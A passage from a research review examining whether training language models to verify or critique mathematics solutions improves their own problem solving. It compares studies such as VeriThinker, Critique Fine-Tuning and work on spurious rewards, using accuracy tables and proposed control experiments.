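- On hard mathematics problems, checking levelled off at around 65%, however well the model could solve.
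- On hard problems about text, solving ability made almost no difference, and checkers did worse than chance.

Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare the given answer with their own. This fails when the checker's own solution is wrong. When checkers rejected correct answers to hard problems, another language model found a mistake in the checker's own solution in 39.1% of cases, based on the checker's written reasoning.

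A checker that solves the problem again only needs to compare two answers at the end, so its verdicts will be about as good as its solutions. This explains much of the correlation between checking and solving without a shared correctness signal. Improving such a model's solving should also improve its checking, but the reverse does not follow, because training in checking could improve the final comparison or make the model more willing to accept answers, and neither would help it solve.

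Rewarding a model for correct verdicts could still improve its solving if the model re-solves each problem as it checks. A correct solution usually leads to a correct verdict, so the reward would favour correct solutions. The model would be writing much the same text when checking and solving, so the two gradients in the formula would probably point in similar directions. This improvement would come from practice in solving, and it should shrink if the model has to give its verdict without writing any reasoning. Improvement through a shared internal feature could remain.

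A model's checking score also depends on whose answers it judges. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors, which are easy to spot. A model that gets better at solving may therefore seem to get worse at checking its own work, because its remaining errors are harder to find. Any test of whether training in one skill improves the other should measure checking on a fixed set of answers.

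### Agreement within one model

Differences between models can't affect a comparison made within a single model. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measured whether the answers that a model is likely to write are also the ones it is likely to accept. For each question and possible answer, they calculated two scores:

solving score = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token

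checking score = ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

They then calculated the correlation between the two across many questions and answers. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, with a dash where the data contained no wrong answers.

| Task | All answers | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category, such as "mammal" for a poodle | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
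| Replacing a word in a sentence | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | – | 0.19 | – |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | – | 0.06 | – |

The correlation of 0.76 is high partly because both scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Two quite different mechanisms would produce strongly correlated scores if each separated them well. The correlations are much lower among right answers alone or wrong answers alone, where this separation can't contribute. In one disagreement, the model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

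The low correlations don't show that the model uses separate features either. A model that completes "A poodle is a kind of" has to divide its probability between "dog", "mammal" and other valid answers, while a checker can accept all of them. Common words also get higher probabilities than rare ones, whether or not they are right. The solving score therefore varies for reasons unrelated to correctness, which lowers the correlation even if both scores draw on the same knowledge.

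Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models to rank their "yes" verdicts in the same order as their solving scores. This is not training for correct verdicts, because the target is the model's own preference, right or wrong, but it does show that changing verdicts can disturb solving. The researchers measured solving as one divided by the rank of the right answer among all possible first tokens, averaged over the questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between verdicts and solving scores on trivia rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but solving fell from 0.53 to 0.10. When they instead measured changes in the verdicts relative to the original model, solving fell only to 0.45. In Llama-3.2-3B, the original method raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.70 and hardly affected solving. The harm therefore seems to depend on the model and the training method.

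### Why correlation across models does not show shared features

Suppose three models solve 20%, 50% and 80% of a set of problems, and judge 55%, 70% and 85% of the answers correctly. Across the models, the correlation between the two is 1. The figures would be the same even if each model had completely separate circuits for solving and checking, as long as both circuits improved as models got larger and trained on more data.

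The 15 models that Zhou and colleagues compared differ in size and training. They range from 2 to 72 billion parameters, not counting GPT-4o, whose size is not public, and most belong to a few families whose members share much of their training. Comparing models of similar size and training would reduce the problem, but it would not remove the effect of checkers that solve each question again.

A correlation across models also compares different models, so it doesn't measure spillover, which is a change within one model. To measure spillover, researchers have to train a model in checking and then test its solving. They also need to train a second copy of the model on the same problems and solutions, but with randomly shuffled verdicts. If only the copy with correct verdicts gets better at solving, the worked solutions can't explain the gain, because both copies trained on them.

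## Does rewarding a model only for its verdicts make it solve better?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the first half of this experiment in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to judge their own answers to mathematics problems, with no reward for solving, and then tested how well the models solved problems. They do not report training a second copy on shuffled verdicts.

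### Training on verdicts alone

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Each of the 1,000 training steps works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and labels it right or wrong.
3. The researchers discard malformed and overlong solutions, along with problems on which all eight answers are wrong. From the rest, they pick 128 answers to a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
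4. The model receives each question with the chosen answer and writes eight outputs, each consisting of reasoning and a verdict.
5. An output earns the reward if its verdict matches the label.

Without the balancing in step 3, a model that usually solves correctly could earn most of the reward by always saying yes.

The method compares each output with the others in its group of eight:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

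Suppose six of the eight verdicts on an answer are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other two get 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct verdicts get an advantage of +0.58 and the mistaken ones −1.73. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in each output accordingly, including the reasoning before the verdict. If all eight verdicts are the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that answer.

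For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained other copies of the models for the same number of steps, rewarding them for right answers. They tested both versions on six sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
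| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Some differences on individual benchmarks are larger than the averages suggest. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on MATH500 after training in checking than after training in solving (74.7% against 70.9%), but much lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%). The comparison also slightly favours checking, because each step of that training produces both solutions and verdicts, while each step of training in solving produces only solutions.

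### How much did the models gain?

The main results compare two trained models and include no untrained model, so a tie could mean that both kinds of training helped equally or that neither helped.

Another experiment, run only on the smallest model, does include an untrained baseline. The researchers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B, most common answer | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
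|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.3% | 52.2% | 22.4% | 14.3% |
| Trained to solve | 0.0% | 54.2% | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| Trained to check | 3.3% | 55.2% | 25.8% | 16.2% |

Training in checking improved solving on three of the four sets, by 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. On MATH500 the gain was 15 of 500 problems. These gains are small, but they show that the model's most common answer was right more often, which makes them more informative than the same gains on single attempts. Reinforcement learning often raises accuracy on single attempts by making a model give its most common answer more consistently, without changing which answer that is.

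The gain at 7 billion parameters is much less certain. A separate study, *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), measured 78.6% on MATH500 for the same Qwen2.5-7B model without extra training, which is higher than either trained version in the table above. The two studies may have prompted or graded the model differently, so the higher score doesn't show that training made the model worse. But it does mean the tie at 7 billion parameters can't count as evidence of a gain.

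The same comparison casts doubt on the claim that training a model to check makes its reasoning more efficient. Before either kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter model used 635 tokens per MATH500 problem in the *VeriThinker* tests. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it used 783 after training in checking and 2,437 after training in solving. The gap may exist because training in solving made the answers longer, while training in checking left their length about the same.

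Long answers could also have lowered the scores of the models trained to solve. Chen and colleagues capped outputs at 10,240 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained to solve averaged 7,053 on AIME 2024, so some of its solutions were probably cut off before reaching an answer. The model trained to check averaged 1,575 tokens on the same problems and would rarely have reached the limit.

Another test does compare trained models with an untrained one. GPT-4.1 rewrote the opening steps of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to 1,545 problems, inserting mistakes, and the models had to continue from there. The model trained to check reached the right answer more often than the other two, and the model trained to solve did hardly better than the untrained one. The researchers take this as evidence that training a model to check teaches it to find and correct its errors. But the model may simply have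 redone the calculations, as may also have happened in Phan and colleagues' experiments with planted mistakes.

### Does the transfer run only one way?

Chen and colleagues report that training models to check solutions also makes them better at solving problems, but training them to solve problems does not make them better at checking. They measured checking by having the models judge solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

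| Correct verdicts | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The claim holds for the two smaller models but not for the largest. At 7 billion parameters, training in solving raised checking accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points gained from training in checking. The paper's training curves, which show the asymmetry most clearly, come from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The figures are also plain accuracies rather than balanced ones, so part of any gain could come from a change in how readily a model answers yes.

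Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that training a model to solve problems also made it slightly better at checking solutions. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve hard mathematics problems until it stopped improving. The trained model then did slightly better at revising its solutions when it checked them itself than when the untrained Qwen3-8B checked them.

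A one-way transfer would be surprising for a single small training step, because the dot product of the two tasks' gradients is the same in either direction. Any lasting asymmetry must therefore come from the length of training or from differences between the tasks. The smallest model's weak point may have been judging solutions. Before training, it judged fewer than half of them correctly, so solving better would have done little to improve its checking. Better solving would help a larger model's checking more, because that model can already compare answers competently.

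The training signal may also matter. Davidson and colleagues point out that when their updated models still accepted the old version of a fact, the training data had not marked that version as false. Rewarding right answers leaves a similar gap, because the model can earn the reward without rejecting anything.

### Checking as practice in solving

The design of Chen and colleagues encourages the checker to solve each problem again. Going by the paper's notation, the checker is given the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, so it has no steps to inspect. If it always works out its own answer and outputs yes when the two match, it gets practice in solving without needing a shared correctness signal.

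| Answer it is given | Its own answer | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | yes | 1 |
| right | wrong | no | 0 |
| wrong | right | no | 1 |
| wrong | wrong in another way | no | 1 |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | yes | 0 |

Half the time, the given answer is right, and an output earns the reward exactly when its own solution is right, just as in training to solve. When the given answer is wrong, nearly every output earns the reward, and only those that repeat the same mistake miss it. The wrong answers come from the model itself, so they are often mistakes it is prone to, and the training discourages them.

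Re-solving would also help explain the asymmetry, because a checker that re-solves the problem practises both solving and comparing answers, while a solver practises only solving. Chen and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that a better checker recognises when its current solution is probably wrong and rechecks only then. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, but counting how often the trained checkers solve the problem before giving a verdict would help distinguish them.

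*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) leaves the same question open for models that read images as well as text. It describes training such a model on about 40,000 pairs of replies, rewarding it for picking the better one. The model also became better at answering questions itself, but the prompt told it to reason before choosing, which again gave it practice in answering.

### Verdicts without written reasoning

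*VeriThinker* trains models to judge solutions without practising writing out their own. Each model is given a problem with a complete worked solution and trained to reply immediately with one of two fixed sentences, one accepting the solution and one rejecting it. Only the tokens of these sentences count towards the loss. This is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, so the model learns to imitate the correct verdict instead of trying out verdicts of its own.

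The training data contained about 350,000 solutions, written by five small Qwen models and labelled right or wrong by their final answers. The researchers kept only problems that had both right and wrong solutions. They trained small matrices added to the attention steps and left the original weights fixed.

The table gives averages over MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It includes scores for the models before training, which are not in the main results of Chen and colleagues.

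| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3% | 64.0% | −30% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.2% | 74.3% | −34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 55.5% | −24% |

Chen and colleagues say this method shortens answers but sometimes slightly reduces accuracy. In these results, though, accuracy fell in only three of the nine combinations of model and problem set, by at most 0.7 points, and every model's average rose. The largest gains were on AIME, where the 14-billion-parameter model improved by 4 to 5 points, or between one and two problems out of 30.

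Shorter answers can't explain all of the improvement. The researchers also trained three ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which already write short solutions. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.2 points on MATH500 and by 0.5 to 1.1 points on GSM8K, while the MATH500 solutions changed in length by only 4% to 12%, and in one case got longer. These small but consistent gains are the best evidence so far that learning to give verdicts can improve solving without written practice. The method did not work well on reasoning models of about 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills.

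The *VeriThinker* researchers also ran a control much like the one missing from the other study. They trained five copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the same problems and solutions with different replies:

- the original sentences
- the same sentences with their meanings reversed, so that the model accepted wrong solutions and rejected right ones
- a single "Yes" or "No"
- the neutral words "North" and "South"
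- replies assigned at random

The first four copies wrote much shorter solutions to MATH500 problems, with accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. The copy trained on random replies did not write shorter solutions. So reading hundreds of thousands of worked solutions was not enough to shorten a copy's own. The replies also had to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

Training on the reversed replies, which taught the model to reject right solutions, shortened its answers just as the original replies did. If the training had worked by making the model more willing to approve of its own work, the reversed replies should have made it recheck more. The result suggests that the training changed how the model represents the difference between right and wrong solutions, and not only how it turns that difference into a verdict. But the control mainly concerns length. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B already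 solves 94% of MATH500, which leaves little room to see whether correct labels improve accuracy.

Another experiment tested when the model rechecks its work. The researchers took 50 correct solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cut each off just before the first "Wait", and measured how likely different versions of the model were to write "Wait" next. Training on verdicts lowered this probability when the solution was left unchanged. When the researchers changed a number to introduce a mistake, such as 3 × 7 = 27, the verdict-trained model was about as likely as the original to write "Wait", or slightly more. Training the model to imitate short solutions lowered the probability both with and without the mistake.

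Part of the drop on correct solutions could come from the researchers choosing positions where the original model had written "Wait", since almost any change to the model might make "Wait" less likely there. But that would not explain why the drop disappeared when the preceding work contained a mistake. The trained model's decision to recheck does seem to depend more on whether that work is right.

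The paper reports verdict accuracy only after training, so it is less clear how much the training improved checking. The three reasoning models correctly judged 87% to 91% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions to MATH500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves about 85% of those problems, so accepting every solution would have scored nearly as well.

### Combining checking with training in solving

Other studies use checking as one part of training a better solver. They show that checking can be useful, but its effect on solving is harder to separate from the effects of the rest of the training.

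In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Seed-OSS-36B on programming contest problems. They first rewarded it for correct verdicts on about 160,000 programs that tests had labelled right or wrong. Its verdict accuracy rose to about 89%, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong programs. They then trained it to write programs. It solved about 38% of 456 hard problems, while a model trained only to write programs levelled off at about 33% with outputs of similar length. The model that had first been trained to check programs kept improving when the researchers raised the limit on output length.

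This is the largest model in any of these experiments, and a gain of five points is about 23 problems. But the model trained in checking had other advantages. It had more training overall, and before the reinforcement learning it imitated 2,000 examples of checking written by a version of the model already trained to solve with reinforcement learning. Its verdicts took about 10,000 tokens each, in which it traced programs and looked for counterexamples, so it had plenty of opportunity to practise solving. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model became better at evaluating correctness internally, but they did not look inside it to find out.

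Chen and colleagues also combined training in solving with training in checking. Alternating between the two gave the 7-billion-parameter model an average accuracy of 40.3%, compared with 38.9% from training in solving alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, alternating gave 29.4%, no better than the 29.5% from checking alone. For both of the two smaller models, 400 steps of checking followed by 600 steps of solving did no better than 1,000 steps of checking. This may be because checking mostly gave these models practice in solving, so more of that practice added little.

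Wu and Raghunathan put a checker inside the training loop. The solver writes a solution, the checker criticises it, and the solver tries again. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. They started from the version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary training, and used problems that the original Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time.

| First attempts, no checker present | Problems the original model never solved | Problems it solved sometimes |
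|---|---|---|
| Before training in the loop | 10.7% | 36.7% |
| After training in the loop | 14.7% | 47.7% |

More of the ordinary training brought no gain. First attempts improved even though the model could have relied on the checker to fix its mistakes. One likely reason is that feedback lets the model solve some problems where every first attempt fails, and training can then reward those successes.

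The reward was for right answers and the checker's weights stayed fixed throughout, so this is not spillover from checking to solving. The checker's quality also made little difference to first attempts. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with a specially trained checker and to 29.8% when the solver criticised its own work. The gap was wider after 20 rounds of feedback (43.3% with the trained checker against 39.4%).

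*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters without reference answers, and the same weights both solve and check. The model usually treats its own most common answer as correct, but when its answers disagree too much, it uses its verdicts to choose. Average accuracy on single attempts was 9.8 points higher than with an earlier method that didn't use verdicts. The verdicts help by supplying better training labels for solving, which they could do even if checking and solving had nothing in common inside the model.

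### Teaching the solver to follow the verdicts

In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to give higher probabilities to the answers those models judge to be right. This reverses the RankAlign experiment, which trained models to make their verdicts follow their solving scores.

Because common answers get higher probabilities than rare ones, the researchers subtract a term for how common an answer is:

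corrected score = ln(probability when asked for a right answer) − ln(probability when asked for a wrong answer)

Take a question that asks for a noble gas, with made-up probabilities:

| Answer | When asked for a right answer | When asked for a wrong answer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.4 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 3.0 |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.2 | −3.0 |

Before the correction, hydrogen ranks above oganesson, although only oganesson is a noble gas. A version of the method that needs less compute subtracts the probability the model assigns to the answer without a question in the prompt.

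Correcting for answer frequency narrows the gap between solving and checking, even without training. On an instruction-following test, the correction that takes less compute raised the correlation between Gemma-2-9B's solving scores and its verdicts from 0.16 to 0.44. This is evidence that the low correlations in the RankAlign study partly reflect how common the answers were.

For each pair of answers to the same question, the training then raised the corrected score of the answer with the stronger yes verdict relative to the other. It also included ordinary training on labelled right answers and correct verdicts, so the fairest comparison is with a model that had only this ordinary training. In five of six combinations of model and task, the better version of the new method ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than ordinary training alone did. With Gemma-4-31B on programming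 tasks, for example, the AUROC was 0.94, against 0.85 for ordinary training and 0.73 for no training. In the sixth combination, Qwen3.5-9B on the same tasks, ordinary training gave the higher AUROC, 0.94 against 0.89.

A model that ranks answers better doesn't necessarily write better ones. Rodriguez and colleagues tested the models on fixed sets of answers, and note that they haven't shown any effect on the answer a model would write first. Their method also changes the solving scores directly, so it can't show how training only the verdicts would affect those scores.

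### Did the training create anything new?

A model might also improve because training connects something it already represents to a new behaviour. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found an example in backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained in long reasoning, with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model made from it.

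They ran both models on the same chains of thought, written by the reasoning model. In each model, they averaged the layer-10 hidden states about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, and subtracted the average over all sampled positions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Steering the reasoning model with either direction made it write words such as "wait" much more often, but neither had this effect on the original model.

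The original model therefore already had the direction but did not use it to backtrack. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the direction's effect more than the direction itself. In the toy model of the previous section, this would be a change in the weights that read the feature z, not in z. Training in checking might similarly teach a model to act on signs of error that it already represents. Its solving could then improve even if its hidden states carried no additional information about correctness.

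The evidence for this comes from only one pair of models and one direction, and the training was in reasoning, not checking. The direction was also a poor predictor of when the model would backtrack on its own. Ward and colleagues conclude that it is probably one of several signals that trigger backtracking. Adding random noise to the hidden states also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than the direction did.

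*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) is a larger-scale comparison of models before and after reasoning training, covering sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It describes each chain of thought as a series of switches between a few internal states, and finds that these states are more distinct after training. Transferring the trained models' dynamics into the original models improved their performance on difficult problems. These findings suggest a broader reorganisation than the backtracking result does, but again the models were not trained in checking.

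No published study appears to have measured a model's internal features before and after training it only to check. The *VeriThinker* experiments would be a good place to start, because they include the same 7-billion-parameter model without this training, trained on correct verdicts, and trained on random verdicts. Fitting new probes to all three as they solve problems would show whether learning to check had strengthened a signal of correctness they use while solving.

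## Does learning to write critiques make a model solve better?

A verdict gives a model only a yes or no to learn from, while a critique gives it hundreds of tokens about what is right and wrong in a solution. Chen and colleagues rewarded verdicts alone and measured only small gains in solving. Training on critiques has produced much larger gains, but these are harder to interpret. A critique often contains correct working, so a model that learns to write critiques may be learning mathematics rather than how to find errors.

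### Learning from a teacher's critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, introduced the method. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model reads a problem and learns to imitate a solution. In critique fine-tuning, it reads a problem x and a candidate solution y, and learns to imitate a teacher model's critique c. Training minimises

loss = −ln P(c | x, y)

Only the tokens of the critique count towards the training loss, so the model doesn't learn to write the candidate solution. In the tests, it solves problems directly, without writing critiques.

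The training data consisted of 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites, about two-thirds of it mathematics. The collection already had solutions, many of them wrong. The teacher, GPT-4o, wrote a critique of each solution and marked about 56% of the solutions as correct. One solution included the claim that mitosis, a type of cell division, helps to produce egg and sperm cells. GPT-4o wrote that a different process, meiosis, produces them, and marked the solution as wrong.

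Wang, Yue and Chen trained three base models, each with 7 billion parameters, to write critiques. For comparison, they trained other copies on 50,000 solutions, using either the original solutions, solutions GPT-4o had approved, or solutions GPT-4o had written. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
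|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original solutions | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Approved solutions | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's solutions | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques raised scores by 3.5 to 10.4 points more than training on the best set of solutions. The gains varied a lot between problem sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 13.6% to 42.3% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, but fell from 91.6% to 90.9% on GSM8K.

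Critiques also tend to be longer than solutions, which might have helped. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques about as long as ordinary solutions. The model averaged 55.2%, still well above the 50.4% it averaged when trained on GPT-4o's solutions.

Adding solutions to the critiques made the result slightly worse. Training on a mixture of the critiques and 50,000 high-quality solutions gave 54.8%, and training on the critiques first and then the solutions gave 51.6%. The researchers suggest that imitating solutions conflicts with learning to criticise them. But training on the solutions alone gave 49.7%, so both combinations scored between solutions alone and critiques alone.

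Wang, Yue and Chen did not measure how well their models judge solutions, so their results don't show that the models solve better because they have become better critics. One of their experiments is evidence against that explanation. They had the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B criticise its own solutions and try again when it found a fault. This lowered its accuracy on MATH by about one or two points at every sampling setting where they compared results with and without self-critique. The model was not a reliable critic of its own work, because it missed real errors and rejected correct solutions.

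### Six hundred critiques of one problem

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, cut the training set to a single problem, about how wind pressure on a sail depends on the sail's area and the wind's speed. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions, and seven commercial models criticised all 100. After removing faulty critiques, the researchers trained models on 600 critiques. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on 600 correct solutions to the same problem, written by the same seven commercial models.

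| Model | Untrained | 600 solutions | 600 critiques | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1% | 18.5% | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 15.4% | 21.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 22.9% | 42.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1% | 24.6% | 36.0% | – |

These are averages over six sets of mathematics problems, slightly different from those in the first study. The last column comes from earlier work that trained models by rewarding right answers to a single problem. Critique training did about as well as this method for the 7-billion-parameter model and took about 5 hours of GPU time instead of more than 120.

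Part of the gain comes from scoring the untrained models too low. Another research group tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B more carefully and measured 32.2%, which reduces the gain from 14.9 points to 10. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same objection to several studies of reinforcement learning. They argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

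Even a gain of 10 points is surprising, because critiques of a sail problem can't teach a model the geometry and number theory that the test problems require. The model must already have been able to solve many of them, but not reliably. Suppose it works step by step 40% of the time, and solves 50% of problems when it does and 10% when it doesn't. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. If training makes it always work step by step, its accuracy rises to 50%, even though it has learned no mathematics.

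Other results fit this explanation. Critiques of four different problems, each used alone, brought the 7-billion-parameter model to between 36.3% and 42.2%, and all four together gave 40.1%, so more problems didn't help. The critiques also didn't have to be flawless. Wang, Yue and Chen found mistakes in about 20% of the 50 critiques they inspected. In an example from the one-problem study, the teacher approved a solution that gave the cube root of 2,048 as 12, when it is about 12.7. While checking the answer, the teacher miscalculated 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32, when it is 27.

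The ability that training brings out could be checking, so this doesn't rule out a shared feature. But three other explanations could also account for the gains.

| Explanation | Control that would test it | Run in these studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any training brings out existing ability | Pair each critique with the wrong solution | No |
| Critiques pass on the teacher's knowledge | Have the model write its own critiques | Yes |
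| Writing critiques is practice in solving | Remove all corrected working from the critiques | No |

### Gains from almost any training signal

Some models improve even when the training signal is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded right answers. Rewarding wrong answers also raised accuracy. They trace these gains to a bias in the rule that limits how far each update can change the model. This bias can strengthen habits the model already has, even if the rewards carry no information. In a follow-up post, they describe an irrelevant prompt that raised the same model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training.

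Researchers disagree about why the meaningless rewards improve scores. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to benchmark answers that the model had memorised. But it assumes part of this conclusion by treating the questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Its training problems come from datasets that are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources.

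Memorised answers can't explain all the gains from critiques. Training on critiques of the sail problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2025 AIME from 10.8% to 14.6%, and that contest took place after the Qwen2.5 models were released. However, the gain amounts to only about one more problem out of 30, averaged over 32 runs. The same model gained 17.8 points on the older MATH500.

Models outside the Qwen family are a better test of whether critiques help, because Shao and colleagues found that meaningless rewards often fail to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Training on critiques of the sail problem improved the Llama model by 4.2 points, and training on the larger set of critiques improved DeepSeek-Math-7B by 7.2. These gains suggest that critiques contain something useful, but they are smaller than the Qwen models' gains of 9 to 19 points.

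The quality of the critiques also mattered. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.0% instead of 57.1%. This suggests that the benefit depends on more than the style of a critique, but the weaker teacher may also have written in a less useful style. It would help to pair the same critiques with solutions they weren't written for, which would keep the style and the mathematics but remove the connection between each solution and its faults. *VeriThinker* included a similar control for verdicts, assigning them at random.

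Another way to identify existing ability is to allow many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after training with rewards for right answers. The trained models solve more problems on the first attempt, but the original models overtake them when given enough attempts per problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that this kind of training changes what the model outputs but not how its hidden states represent arithmetic errors. So a model can become a better solver without a better internal error signal. Applying the same analysis to a model trained on critiques would show whether that training changes how the model represents errors. Phan and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of using their critique vector as a target for training checkers.

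### The teacher's knowledge

The critique about mitosis contains a fact about biology, so a model trained to write it may learn the fact without getting better at finding faults.

Training on GPT-4o's solutions is a partial control, because it also transfers some of GPT-4o's knowledge. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 19.3 points for training on critiques. It slightly lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 11.2 points from critiques. GPT-4o's knowledge may therefore explain part of the gain from critiques, but it doesn't easily explain why critiques work better than solutions from the same teacher.

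In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained each model on its own critiques instead of a teacher's. Each model solved mathematics problems and then criticised its solutions in a long chain of thought. The researchers trained it only on the critiques that agreed with the reference answer. They also trained copies of the model on the same number of its own correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

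| Model | Before | Own solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 47.2% | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

The two larger models improved by 3.2 and 1.7 points without a stronger teacher. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter model is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried seven mixtures of critiques and reported the one that scored highest on the test sets. The other six scored 60.2% to 60.8%, still better than training on solutions.

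On AIME 2024, training on a stronger model's critiques helped little more than training on the model's own. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55.6% to 60.2% with either its own critiques or DeepSeek-R1's. With 16 attempts per problem, it reached 90.0% with R1's critiques and 86.7% with its own, a difference of one problem out of 30. Training on its own solutions also gave 86.7%, so this test provides no evidence that training on its own critiques lets the model solve problems that training on solutions would not.

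Two studies that put critiques in the prompt also suggest that the critic doesn't need to know more than the solver. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), strong models improved their answers after reading critiques by weaker ones. In *CritICL* (2026), a model reads critiques of mistakes similar to those it is likely to make. These helped more than generic critiques by a GPT model, correct worked examples, or critiques matched to the wrong kind of mistake. Both studies tested the effect of reading critiques, so they don't show what a model learns from writing them.

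### Critiques as practice in solving

A critic often has to work out the right solution to explain what is wrong with another one. The one-problem study prompted the teachers to provide the correct solution whenever they found a mistake. The reflection study kept critiques of wrong solutions for training only if they reached the right answer. Both models therefore learned to write correct working, even though they trained only on critiques.

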